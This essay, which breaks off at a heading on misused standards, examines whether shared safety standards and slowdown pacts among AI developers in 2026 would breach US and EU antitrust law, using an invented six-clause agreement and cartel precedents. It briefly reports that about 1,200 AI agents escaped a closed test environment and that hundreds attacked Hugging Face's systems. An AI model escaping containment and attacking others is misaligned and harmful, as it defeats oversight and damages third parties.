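# Publishing Safety Standards Agreed Between AI Developers, and the Concern about Collusion

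## What a shared safety standard is, and why rivals who agree on one are suspected

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In 2026 these include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk's xAI (also called SpaceXAI). They compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, and they face much the same dangers. A model that helps someone break into computer networks, or that works against its developer's instructions, is a problem whichever company trained it. A shared safety standard is a set of safety rules that two or more competing developers agree to follow.

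Most such rules depend on a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards, delay or stop. In a rule outlined by the law firm Holland & Knight, a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate must pass certain alignment checks (tests of whether it does what its developers intend) before the developer trains it further or releases it. When competitors choose the success rate and the checks together, their agreement is subject to antitrust law, the law against agreements and conduct that restrict competition. Outside the United States, it is usually called competition law.

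### Frameworks, standards and slowdowns

A developer can write safety rules for itself, and several already publish such rules, usually called safety frameworks. A developer can adopt and change them without anyone else's consent. The main US provision on collusion covers only agreements, so a company that makes a commitment on its own faces little risk under it unless someone can show that the commitment was part of an agreement with a rival.

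A shared safety standard is an open agreement of that sort. If it only sets the tests a model must pass before release, each developer can still train as fast as it can, and the first to build good safeguards gets to market first. Releases may well be delayed, but the cause would be a failed test.

An agreement to slow development goes further and sets the pace directly. The parties might cap the computing power used in a training run, or require a wait of some months between models. These limits would apply even to a developer whose model had passed every test. Antitrust lawyers call this an output restriction, which is an agreement between competitors to produce, develop or release less, or later.

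In practice, a safety standard can amount to an agreement to slow down. If the parties set a threshold so low that every new model crosses it, and then require safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build, they stop development about as surely as if they had agreed to stop. Holland & Knight think a court would treat a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company keeps its own timetable. Much of what developers proposed in 2026 falls between the two.

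### Why developers want common rules

Suppose two developers each have a powerful model nearly ready, and each can release it now or spend three months on safeguards. In this example, with invented numbers, each gains 3 if both wait. If both release now, each gains only 1, because they share the market as before and run a higher risk of disaster. If only one waits, it gains nothing and the other gains 4. Each developer therefore does better by releasing now, whether the other waits (4 instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0). So both release, and each gains 1 instead of the 3 it would have gained if both had waited.

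Social scientists call this a collective action problem. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied the idea to AI in their 2019 paper *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argued that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety. Companies are more likely to cooperate, they wrote, if they trust each other to do so, if all of them gain a good deal when everyone does, and if a company loses little by being the only careful one. Cooperation is also more likely if cheating brings only a small advantage and general cheating hurts everybody. A shared standard with some means of checking helps mainly by building trust, because each party can see whether the others are keeping to it.

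The developers' own accounts are consistent with this. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable rules, and that pausing training of its most capable models in September 2026 hurt its competitive position. Anthropic delayed the main training of a new model by at least six weeks, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "very substantial" in a race where the American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports.

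All of this comes from people who work at the companies, and a company that wants permission to coordinate has a reason to stress how hard it is to be careful alone. Both companies did delay, without any agreement. A company evidently loses something by being the only careful one, but less than the zero in the example suggests.

Amodei also describes how competition can encourage responsible practices. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recalls asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then became much more interested in the practice. He calls this the Race to the Top and thinks people underestimate it. If he is right about its strength, the case for an agreement is weaker, because competition would already bring about some of what the agreement is meant to achieve.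 Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division at the US Department of Justice, goes further. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". Whether competition does more to encourage responsible practices or to discourage them is an empirical question that anecdotes about recruits and six-week delays don't settle.

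### Why courts distrust agreements between rivals

The same example, with the same numbers, describes a price cartel if waiting stands for keeping prices high and releasing stands for cutting them. Each seller is tempted to undercut the other, both earn more if neither does, and an agreement with some means of checking compliance solves their problem. A judge who looks only at the benefit to the parties can't distinguish this agreement from one on safeguards. The difference is in the effect on everyone else, since the public may gain when rivals agree on safeguards, but customers pay more when they agree on prices.

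In the United States the governing law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce". Taken literally, this would outlaw much ordinary business, so the Supreme Court has long read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must first prove an agreement, which need not be written. Courts can infer one from what companies said and did, but the fact that they behaved alike is not enough by itself. The next question is whether the restraint is unreasonable, and the answer depends heavily on which test the court uses.

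Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain agreements between competitors without hearing their justification. The rule covers price fixing, bid rigging, market division and "naked" output restrictions, which have no purpose except to limit competition. The classic case is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), in which oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to keep the price from falling. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification, however compelling, would save an agreement that a court had put in this class.

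Most other agreements come under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. As the Supreme Court described the rule in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition. The defendants must then show a benefit to competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit.

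Under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, which causes trouble for anyone who defends one on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is dangerous. A developer that defends a pact by saying that the race between developers is unsafe comes close to making the same argument. It has a stronger defence if it can say that the standard lets customers compare models, or makes them willing to buy a kind of product they would otherwise avoid, because a court can weigh those benefits.

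Under the Clayton Act, anyone whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation can recover three times their loss, known as treble damages, plus their lawyers' fees. If customers together prove a loss of $100 million, the award is $300 million, and a court can make any one participant in the violation pay all of it. The Justice Department can also prosecute a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act as a felony, though it generally does so only for conduct under the per se rule.

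European law reaches similar results through different rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies, and looser forms of coordination, whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that limit or control technical development, which describes an AI slowdown more directly than anything in the wording of the Sherman Act. Forbidden agreements are void, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Private plaintiffs recover their actual loss, not triple damages as under US law.

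Article 101 also exempts agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress; give consumers a fair share of the benefit; contain only indispensable restrictions; and leave real competition in the market. A safety standard might meet all four, but the parties have to judge that for themselves, because in 2004 the EU abolished the system under which companies could submit an agreement and receive an exemption in advance. The Commission can still give informal guidance on novel cases, though this is much weaker than an exemption, so Constantin's claim in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) that Europe has nobody to ask is slightly too strong.

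A pact between AI developers could leave customers with weaker models, later and at higher prices, and critics in 2026 have been at least as concerned about its effect on companies outside the pact. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's ideas for legislation as "regulatory capture", arguing that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and the makers of small custom models can't. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, told an audience in Washington that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same charge at greater length. Sacks is objecting to a law, and US antitrust law generally leaves competitors free to lobby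 for one together. But his point about fixed costs applies equally to a private standard with expensive tests, particularly if customers or insurers come to insist on it.

Rivals who agree on a safety standard may also be suspected of agreeing to limit safety. They may intend their rules as a minimum that each of them can exceed, but the same rules can serve as a maximum if the parties also have an understanding, open or tacit, that nobody will do better. The text of the agreement could be identical in both cases.

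### The calls for coordination in 2026

Proposals to pause or slow AI go back at least to 2023. Amodei thought they made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons he changed his mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he says has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. The second is an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) got out of a closed test environment and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

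The staff statement, published the same month, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Also in July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-wide standards body that would write and maintain common rules and test frontier models before release (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, the three companies had privately discussed creating such a body before Amodei said anything in public.

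He did so on 12 September, with a three-step plan. First, every frontier developer would take in embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists, for instance from the testing organisation METR, with the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this alone. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate with each other.

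The second step thus mentions a shared standard and a slowdown in the same sentence. Amodei saw the legal difficulty. He wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, and a footnote mentions waivers of antitrust restrictions. He considered regulation of all US frontier developers the most effective way to set the pace, since it would also cover unwilling developers. But laws take time, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that, in the meantime, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards".

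The essay relies on the evaluators for disclosure. They would verify that a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. This arrangement could show that a company is keeping its commitments without revealing its research plans to competitors. Someone would still have to decide how much the evaluators may tell the public.

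*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said that his company would also take in embedded evaluators. Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and tied it to his standards body. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared a July interview in which he had suggested that developers give competitors access to their models before release to look for security risks. Musk's idea would probably worry an antitrust lawyer most, because it gives competitors access to unreleased products.

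These replies are encouraging as statements about safety, but they are also evidence that four competitors said within a day that they favour developing their products more slowly. About a week later, four consumers had sued, and their complaint draws on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). On 29 September, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to police themselves. Later in the autumn, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* treats this episode as a sign of how hard it is to get all the developers to agree.

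On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a longer statement. Amodei's second essay is mostly about legislation. He asks for required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, powers to control the pace of frontier development, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the government could block training or release. Amodei also writes that complying with a federal law should not shield a company from liability for harm, and that the law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the latter passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

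One change of wording deserves attention. In September the second step had developers coordinating to establish common standards. In November Amodei sums it up as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. This may be no more than compression, but an arrangement that a government imposes carries much less antitrust risk than one that competitors make among themselves. Where the second essay touches on publication, it is in favour: other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone has published them, and detailed public analyses of risk make for better oversight by society. (Anthropic had become a listed company two weeks before, so Amodei was by then also speaking to shareholders.)

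The memo from Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, *People must remain in control of the future*, is more directly about a shared standard. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* sets out the memo's two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, which can move as confidence in safety techniques grows. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each successive capability threshold. The reason given is again the collective action problem, since common rules would keep the more cautious developers from falling behind. The memo proposes that the criteria for the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

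As the most promising basis for the thresholds, alongside other evaluations, OpenAI names perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the word that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ words its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. The result depends on the text and on how the model splits it into pieces, so a threshold for several companies would need a common test text and way of counting.

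OpenAI says it will publish its progress on this measure over time, despite the competitive sensitivity. Outsiders, including Anthropic and Google, could then follow how close the company is to a threshold. The two rivals could also make a fair guess at when OpenAI would have to stop and build safeguards. Antitrust lawyers call facts that help rivals predict one another's conduct "competitively sensitive information", and competitors who exchange it invite suspicion even when they have made no other agreement.

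Anyone deciding whether to publish a shared standard therefore has to consider whether publication would make the agreement less suspect and whether it would weaken the standard. Cartels usually keep their agreements secret, but the plaintiffs in September relied on public statements. Companies might also promise less when everyone can hold them to it.

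## Which clauses of a shared standard look like collusion

A safety agreement can contain both a clause that defines a test and one that sets when rivals will release their products. An antitrust lawyer would object strongly to the second but barely to the first. The practical way to judge a shared standard is therefore to ask, clause by clause, what it stops a company from doing to win customers. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours free markets, recommended a similar approach when the US antitrust agencies invited comments in February 2026 on collaborations between competitors. It said the agencies should ask whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding others or suppressing innovation, rather than whether competitors coordinate in some formal sense.

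### An invented agreement between three developers

Suppose three frontier developers, firms A, B and C, sign an agreement with six clauses. The firms and the agreement are invented.

1. Each firm will run the same test of autonomous hacking ability on every new model. The model has to break into a practice network without human help.
2. A model crosses the threshold if it completes the test in at least 3 of 10 runs.
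3. A firm will not release a model above the threshold until it has put a listed set of minimum safeguards in place, such as filters that block hacking requests.
4. No firm will release any new model until 60 days after the test.
5. No firm will adopt safeguards that cost more than those on the list.
6. Each firm will tell the other two its planned release dates in advance.

Someone could in good faith propose a wait to allow time for second thoughts, a cost limit to keep the smallest firm from dropping out, and notice of release dates to avoid surprises. But these clauses carry very different legal risks.

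The common test (clause 1) looks the least like collusion. Firm A can still train whatever it likes, run further tests and try to get better results than B, and customers gain results they can compare. Anthropic and OpenAI did something close to this in 2025, when each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, surveys such arrangements in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). He thinks joint testing and the sharing of incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. On the law and policy site Lawfare in March 2026, he was more cautious about cooperation that gives rivals access to unreleased models, where the law is less certain. If B tests A's next model, B learns what A is about to sell. The test would also become more suspect if the three firms kept smaller rivals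 from using it.

A threshold (clause 2) is only a definition until another clause attaches a consequence to it, but it matters who applies it. Ten runs are few enough that chance can decide the result. If the runs are independent, a model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time has about a 32 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, and one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has about a 62 per cent chance. Two equally capable models can easily get different results, and a firm will eventually ask for a rerun. If A, B and C decide such requests together, B and C are voting on whether A may sell its product. Having an outside tester apply a fixed rule for reruns avoids this.

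The minimum safeguards (clause 3) restrict competition a little, because no firm can undercut the others by leaving them out. A court would probably judge the clause under the rule of reason, and the firms could then point to a benefit. Business customers can't easily inspect a model's safeguards, so they may buy more readily if they know that every model above the threshold has the listed ones. This clause also leaves each firm free to do more than the minimum.

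### The wait and the release dates

The 60-day wait (clause 4) applies to every new model, including one that comes nowhere near the threshold. For such a model, the clause keeps a finished product off the market even though the test has revealed no danger that would justify the wait. This is an output restriction, and the firms would run a serious risk of condemnation under the per se rule.

The firms could redraft the clause so that a model above the threshold stays unreleased until an outside tester confirms that its safeguards work. A firm with good safeguards might then release its model after two weeks, while a firm with poor ones waits half a year. Unlike a fixed wait, this would give both firms a reason to build safeguards quickly.

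Customers are the obvious people to complain about an agreed delay, and some already have. In a proposed class action of September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini claim that the developers' alleged agreement to slow down makes their paid subscriptions less valuable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow for safety, but they object to competitors arranging this among themselves. They don't mind the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement exists, and a signed text like the invented one would prove it.

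Notice of release dates (clause 6) looks milder, since each firm may still release whenever it likes. But if B learns in January that A will release nothing before March, B can stop hurrying. Felstead gives projected release dates as an example of information that can soften competition even without a formal agreement. Under US law, exchanging information is not illegal per se, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), though a plaintiff can use the exchange as evidence of an agreement about the dates. Notice looks worse when combined with a 60-day wait, because members of a cartel would need it to check that everyone was waiting.

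The notice also has no clear safety benefit. If a model can hack, the people who need warning are the makers of the software it might attack and the government's security agencies. A safety clause would require notice to them, and B and C could find out on the day of release.

The invented agreement has no clause on prices or dividing customers, but developers could plausibly add one because safeguards cost money. Felstead gives the examples of two developers who refuse to sell their safest models below a certain price, and two who agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers to avoid duplicating effort. Both arrangements fall under the per se rule, whatever the parties meant to do with the savings.

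### Floors and ceilings

The minimum safeguards are a floor, a level of safety that each party must meet and may exceed. Clause 5, the promise not to adopt costlier safeguards, is a ceiling, which means an open or tacit agreement not to exceed a given level of safety. It is the hardest of the six clauses to defend because it restricts both competition and safety. With both clauses in force, all three firms settle at roughly the level that the minimum safeguards set.

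Companies can have understandable reasons to want a ceiling on safeguards. Firm C, the smallest, may fear that A and B will make expensive safeguards the norm. All three may fear that if one of them shows that a stronger safeguard is practical, a regulator will require it of everyone.

Two cases about cars show how cooperation on a public good can end up limiting how much each company does to provide it. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*. Since the 1950s the companies had run a joint programme to reduce smog from cars, with an agreement to share patents. The government alleged that they had used this programme as cover for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and to install them only on dates that suited all of them.

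Events in California made the charge easier to believe. State law required exhaust controls once a state board had approved two workable devices, and the carmakers had said they could not fit any before the 1967 models. In 1964 the board approved four devices from outside suppliers, so the requirement took effect for the 1966 models. The carmakers then announced they could have their own devices ready for 1966.

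The companies settled within the year through a consent decree, a court order whose terms the two sides agree on without a trial. The decree barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about them, and it required them to license the relevant patents royalty-free. They admitted nothing, and no court decided whether the programme had been illegal, so the case is a warning more than a precedent. A federal appeals court did rule on an agreement about quality in *National Macaroni Manufacturers Association v. FTC* (1965). Pasta makers had agreed during a durum wheat shortage to use a blend that was only half durum, and the court treated this as price fixing because it held down the price they paid for durum.

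The European case is more recent and closer to the invented agreement. Diesel cars produce nitrogen oxides, and carmakers can remove most of these by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust from a tank that the driver has to refill. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) discussed this technology at regular technical meetings. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), they coordinated the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and the distances a car could travel between refills from June 2009 to October 2014. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) explains that they also reached a common understanding on how much AdBlue a car would use on average.

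None of this sounds like a promise to pollute, but the figures depend on one another. If a tank holds $V$ litres and has to last $R$ kilometres, the car can use on average no more than

$$c = \frac{V}{R}$$

litres per kilometre. With invented numbers, a 16-litre tank that has to last 16,000 kilometres allows one litre per 1,000 kilometres. A carmaker that wanted cleaner exhaust would have to inject more AdBlue, and for that it would need either a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Once the companies had coordinated both, they had limited the cleaning as well. AI developers could produce a ceiling in the same way without writing anything like clause 5. If they agreed on how many tests to run and also on how much to spend on testing, they would have capped the thoroughness of each test.

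The Commission objected to the carmakers' agreement not to compete on cleaning beyond what the law required, so compliance with the legal minimum was no defence. Nor did the Commission have to prove that the air was dirtier as a result, because it treated the conduct as an infringement by object, meaning conduct that is harmful to competition by its nature. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* maintains that BMW consistently built tanks well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission acknowledged this in its decision. The Commission still fined BMW. Firms A, B and C could therefore be penalised for agreeing on a cost limit even if all three ignored it.

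The fines came to €875,189,000, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021). La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules* puts Volkswagen's share at about €502 million and BMW's at about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission. Each signatory of a doubtful safety agreement has the same incentive to report the others. The Commission took a further 20 per cent off the fines because the theory was new. It had never before prosecuted a cartel solely for limiting technical development, according to Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*. A developer who agreed to a ceiling today could hardly count on the same discount.

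On the day of the decision, the European Commission's competition department also wrote to the companies about eight other things they had done together that it saw no reason to investigate further. Its reasons are a useful guide to what competitors may safely standardise.

| What the carmakers did together | Why the department left it alone |
|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company entered its own data for each car model |
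| Focused joint development on liquid systems | Each remained free to develop and sell other technologies |
| Standardised the filler neck of the tank | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, with no apparent loss of cleaning |
| Wrote joint specifications for parts | These set minimum quality, and each company could require more |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could offer one product that suited all the cars |
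| Discussed how to warn drivers to refill | Customers did not appear to choose a car by its warning system, and a common one could help people who changed cars |
| Discussed a supply network for AdBlue | The cars needed one, and the companies could share demand data if it was anonymous and aggregated |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | It concerned only legislation, and the companies could not use it to coordinate their conduct in the market |

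The common hacking test resembles the filler neck, a shared connection that doesn't limit how good each maker's product can be. The minimum safeguards resemble the specifications for parts, since each party can exceed them. But the department noted that the specifications did not appear to determine how well the exhaust systems worked, whereas a list of safeguards is meant to affect how safe a model is. The supply network suggests another way to fix the notice of release dates. If evaluators need to plan their staffing, each firm could tell them its dates in confidence, and they could publish only the total number of models they expect in a quarter. The letter gives a department's view, not a Commission decision, so a company that relied on it would have a good argument but no guarantee that the Commission would accept it.

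Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and former second in command at the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has warned AI developers about ceilings in particular. According to the French technology site Clubic, he thinks a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could bring accusations of manipulating quality, meaning that rivals agree not to improve their products. This plainly covers clause 5, and it could also reach an agreement that has no such clause. Suppose that firm A had stronger safeguards than the list before it signed and cut them back to the list afterwards. This alone would not prove a tacit ceiling, because A may have decided independently to save money, but a plaintiff would certainly look for evidence of one in A's emails from that month. It is easy to include a sentence saying that each party may exceed the list, and it helps most if some party actually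 does.

### Why safety may fail as a defence

If a plaintiff challenged the 60-day wait, the firms would want to argue that fast releases are dangerous. But in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider a similar argument that competitive bidding made buildings unsafe.

The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The Court reasoned that a court applying the rule of reason may ask only whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition, so its decision did not rest on whether the ban made buildings safer. In the Court's view, the society had in effect admitted to suppressing competition, since the ban protected the public only by preventing competition on price. The Court called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the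 Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the country and one profession could not decide otherwise for its own market.

The Court also anticipated the reply that some products are too dangerous for the ordinary rule. It observed that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all do serious harm if badly made, and that an exception for dangerous goods would amount to repealing the Act. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington had refused to take on poor defendants until the city paid more, and argued that the defendants would get better representation as a result. The Court condemned the boycott under the per se rule despite this argument.

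In the engineers' case, the Court did accept that a profession's ethical rules might promote competition, and it gave preventing deception as a proper aim for them. A common test fits this reasoning well because it makes it harder for a developer to exaggerate how safe its model is. The minimum safeguards fit it fairly well, but a wait that applies to safe and unsafe models alike does not fit it at all.

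In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks there may be merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a pause that depends on test results and has someone to monitor it. This seems right up to a point, but a badly designed bridge also endangers people who never hired an engineer. The difference is the scale of the possible harm, and it's uncertain whether judges would make an exception for scale or leave that to Congress.

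### The argument that preventing a catastrophe protects output

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, is more confident. In a LinkedIn post reported by Clubic, he argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition and, separately, that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them.

The argument about output has the merit of avoiding the engineers' mistake. Lawrence doesn't treat competition as the danger. He treats a disaster as the thing that would reduce output, because customers can't buy models from an industry that has collapsed or that a government has shut down. Suppose that a wait costs $d$ days of sales, that a serious accident would close the market for $L$ days, and that the wait lowers the probability of the accident by $\Delta p$. The wait then increases expected output only if

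$$\Delta p \times L > d$$

If an accident would close the market for two years, or 730 days, a 60-day wait has to lower its probability by more than 60/730, about 8 percentage points. If the market would stay closed for twenty years, a little over 0.8 of a percentage point is enough. (This somewhat overstates the cost of the wait, since the firms would go on selling their older models.)

So Lawrence could be right if the disaster is bad enough and the wait is effective enough, but nobody can prove either number in court. There is no record of such accidents from which to estimate $\Delta p$, and the worst outcomes, which most strongly support the argument, have the least evidence. The engineers could have made the same argument by pointing out that collapsed buildings are bad for the building trade. And if the court applies the per se rule, it won't consider these numbers at all.

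The argument from ancillary restraints is better suited to a safety standard. An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that serves a larger lawful arrangement and is reasonably necessary to it. For example, someone selling a shop might promise the buyer not to open another one across the street. The promise restricts competition, but without it nobody would pay a fair price for the shop. If a restraint qualifies, the court judges it under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. The doctrine therefore gives the firms a chance to justify themselves, which is less protection than Lawrence's post suggests.

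The US agencies took much the same position in their 2000 guidelines on collaborations between competitors. They would apply the rule of reason to an agreement that was "reasonably related" to a real pooling of effort and "reasonably necessary" for its benefits, even if they would otherwise condemn that type of agreement. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, but the doctrine comes from the courts and remains in force.

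The doctrine separates the clauses of the invented agreement rather well. The joint testing is the larger lawful arrangement. If outside testers need three weeks with a finished model, a promise not to release it during those three weeks is arguably ancillary, because otherwise the results would come too late to be useful. A 60-day wait is longer than the test requires, and the firms would have to explain the other 39 days. Testing does not require giving rivals notice of release dates, and the limit on the cost of safeguards contributes nothing to the testing.

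John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers' own statements have put them in a difficult position. According to Clubic, he believes they could have emphasised the joint development of safety protocols and presented slower releases as only a consequence. This is good advice for companies that care mainly about the protocols, but it won't help much if they want a slowdown and describe it as something else, because investigators can demand emails, chat messages and internal notes, and question executives about them.

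### Coordinated pausing

One detailed proposal for a pause shows how much the risk depends on design. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and stops work on similar models. The other developers hear of the failure and stop work on their own similar models, and nobody publishes related research. The developers then investigate the danger and add precautions, and resume work only once they have met certain safety thresholds.

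Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each. From the safest to the riskiest, they are:

- Pausing by law. A statute or regulation requires the pause, and developers who obey it do not violate antitrust law.
- Voluntary pausing. Nobody promises anything, and each developer decides for itself under public pressure. This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.
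- A mutual auditor. Each developer signs its own contract with the same outside auditor, and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure, whether the model that failed is its own or a competitor's. Felstead sees an arguable case for the rule of reason here.
- A pausing agreement. The developers contract with one another to pause. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat this as an output restriction and condemn it per se.

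A company's voluntary pause can become an agreement with a competitor without the company quite noticing. In its charter, as Felstead quotes it, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI can decide alone to stop competing, but it would presumably need the other company's consent to assist the project, and the charter provides for case-by-case agreements. The two competitors would then have an understanding that one of them will stop competing.

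Lawyers would argue most over the mutual auditor version. The developers never sign anything with one another, but this may not help them much. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked each to impose certain terms on competing cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court upheld the trial court's inference that they had agreed with one another, because each knew the plan depended on the others. Developers who sign identical contracts with one auditor, each knowing the rest have done so, are in a similar position.

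The developers have a better argument about necessity. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some rules, though the NCAA still lost under the rule of reason. Felstead suggests that an independent auditor with objective tests could support an argument by analogy. The analogy looks weak because AI developers already sell their models without any such agreement. It would be stronger if insurers or customers refused to deal with a developer that lacked the audit.

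Felstead's later article points out that any pause based on promises would need commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating to work, and that a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that the competitors had an agreement. Even a developer with a good defence risks years of litigation and treble damages, and state attorneys general need not follow the federal government's lead.

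The invented agreement avoids the part of coordinated pausing that looks most like collusion, because a failure by A's model doesn't oblige B or C to do anything. This weakens safety less than it may seem to, because all three firms run the same test. If B has a similar model, its own result will probably put it above the threshold too, and B will need the same safeguards. The agreement does leave a gap for dangers the common test doesn't cover. If A finds one, it can warn the others and the public without asking anyone to stop, and B can then decide for itself what to do.

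## Who should write the standard, and who may take part

Suppose the three invented firms drop the wait, the spending limit and the notice of release dates, but keep the common hacking test, the threshold of 3 runs in 10 and the list of minimum safeguards. Someone still has to design the test, set the threshold and draw up the list, and whoever does so can favour one firm's products over another's.

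A fourth invented developer, firm D, is small and makes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The list requires filters that block hacking requests. A, B and C can run such filters because every request passes through their servers. D can ship a filter with its model, but a customer can remove it. In effect the list rules out any open-weight model above the threshold, though it never mentions open weights. D hasn't signed and may ignore the list, but it will have little choice if insurers, cloud companies or government buyers start to ask for compliance. A, B and C may have chosen filters only because filters work, but D will suspect that they wanted to exclude competitors, and it will want to know who took part in writing the list.

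### How companies have misused standards

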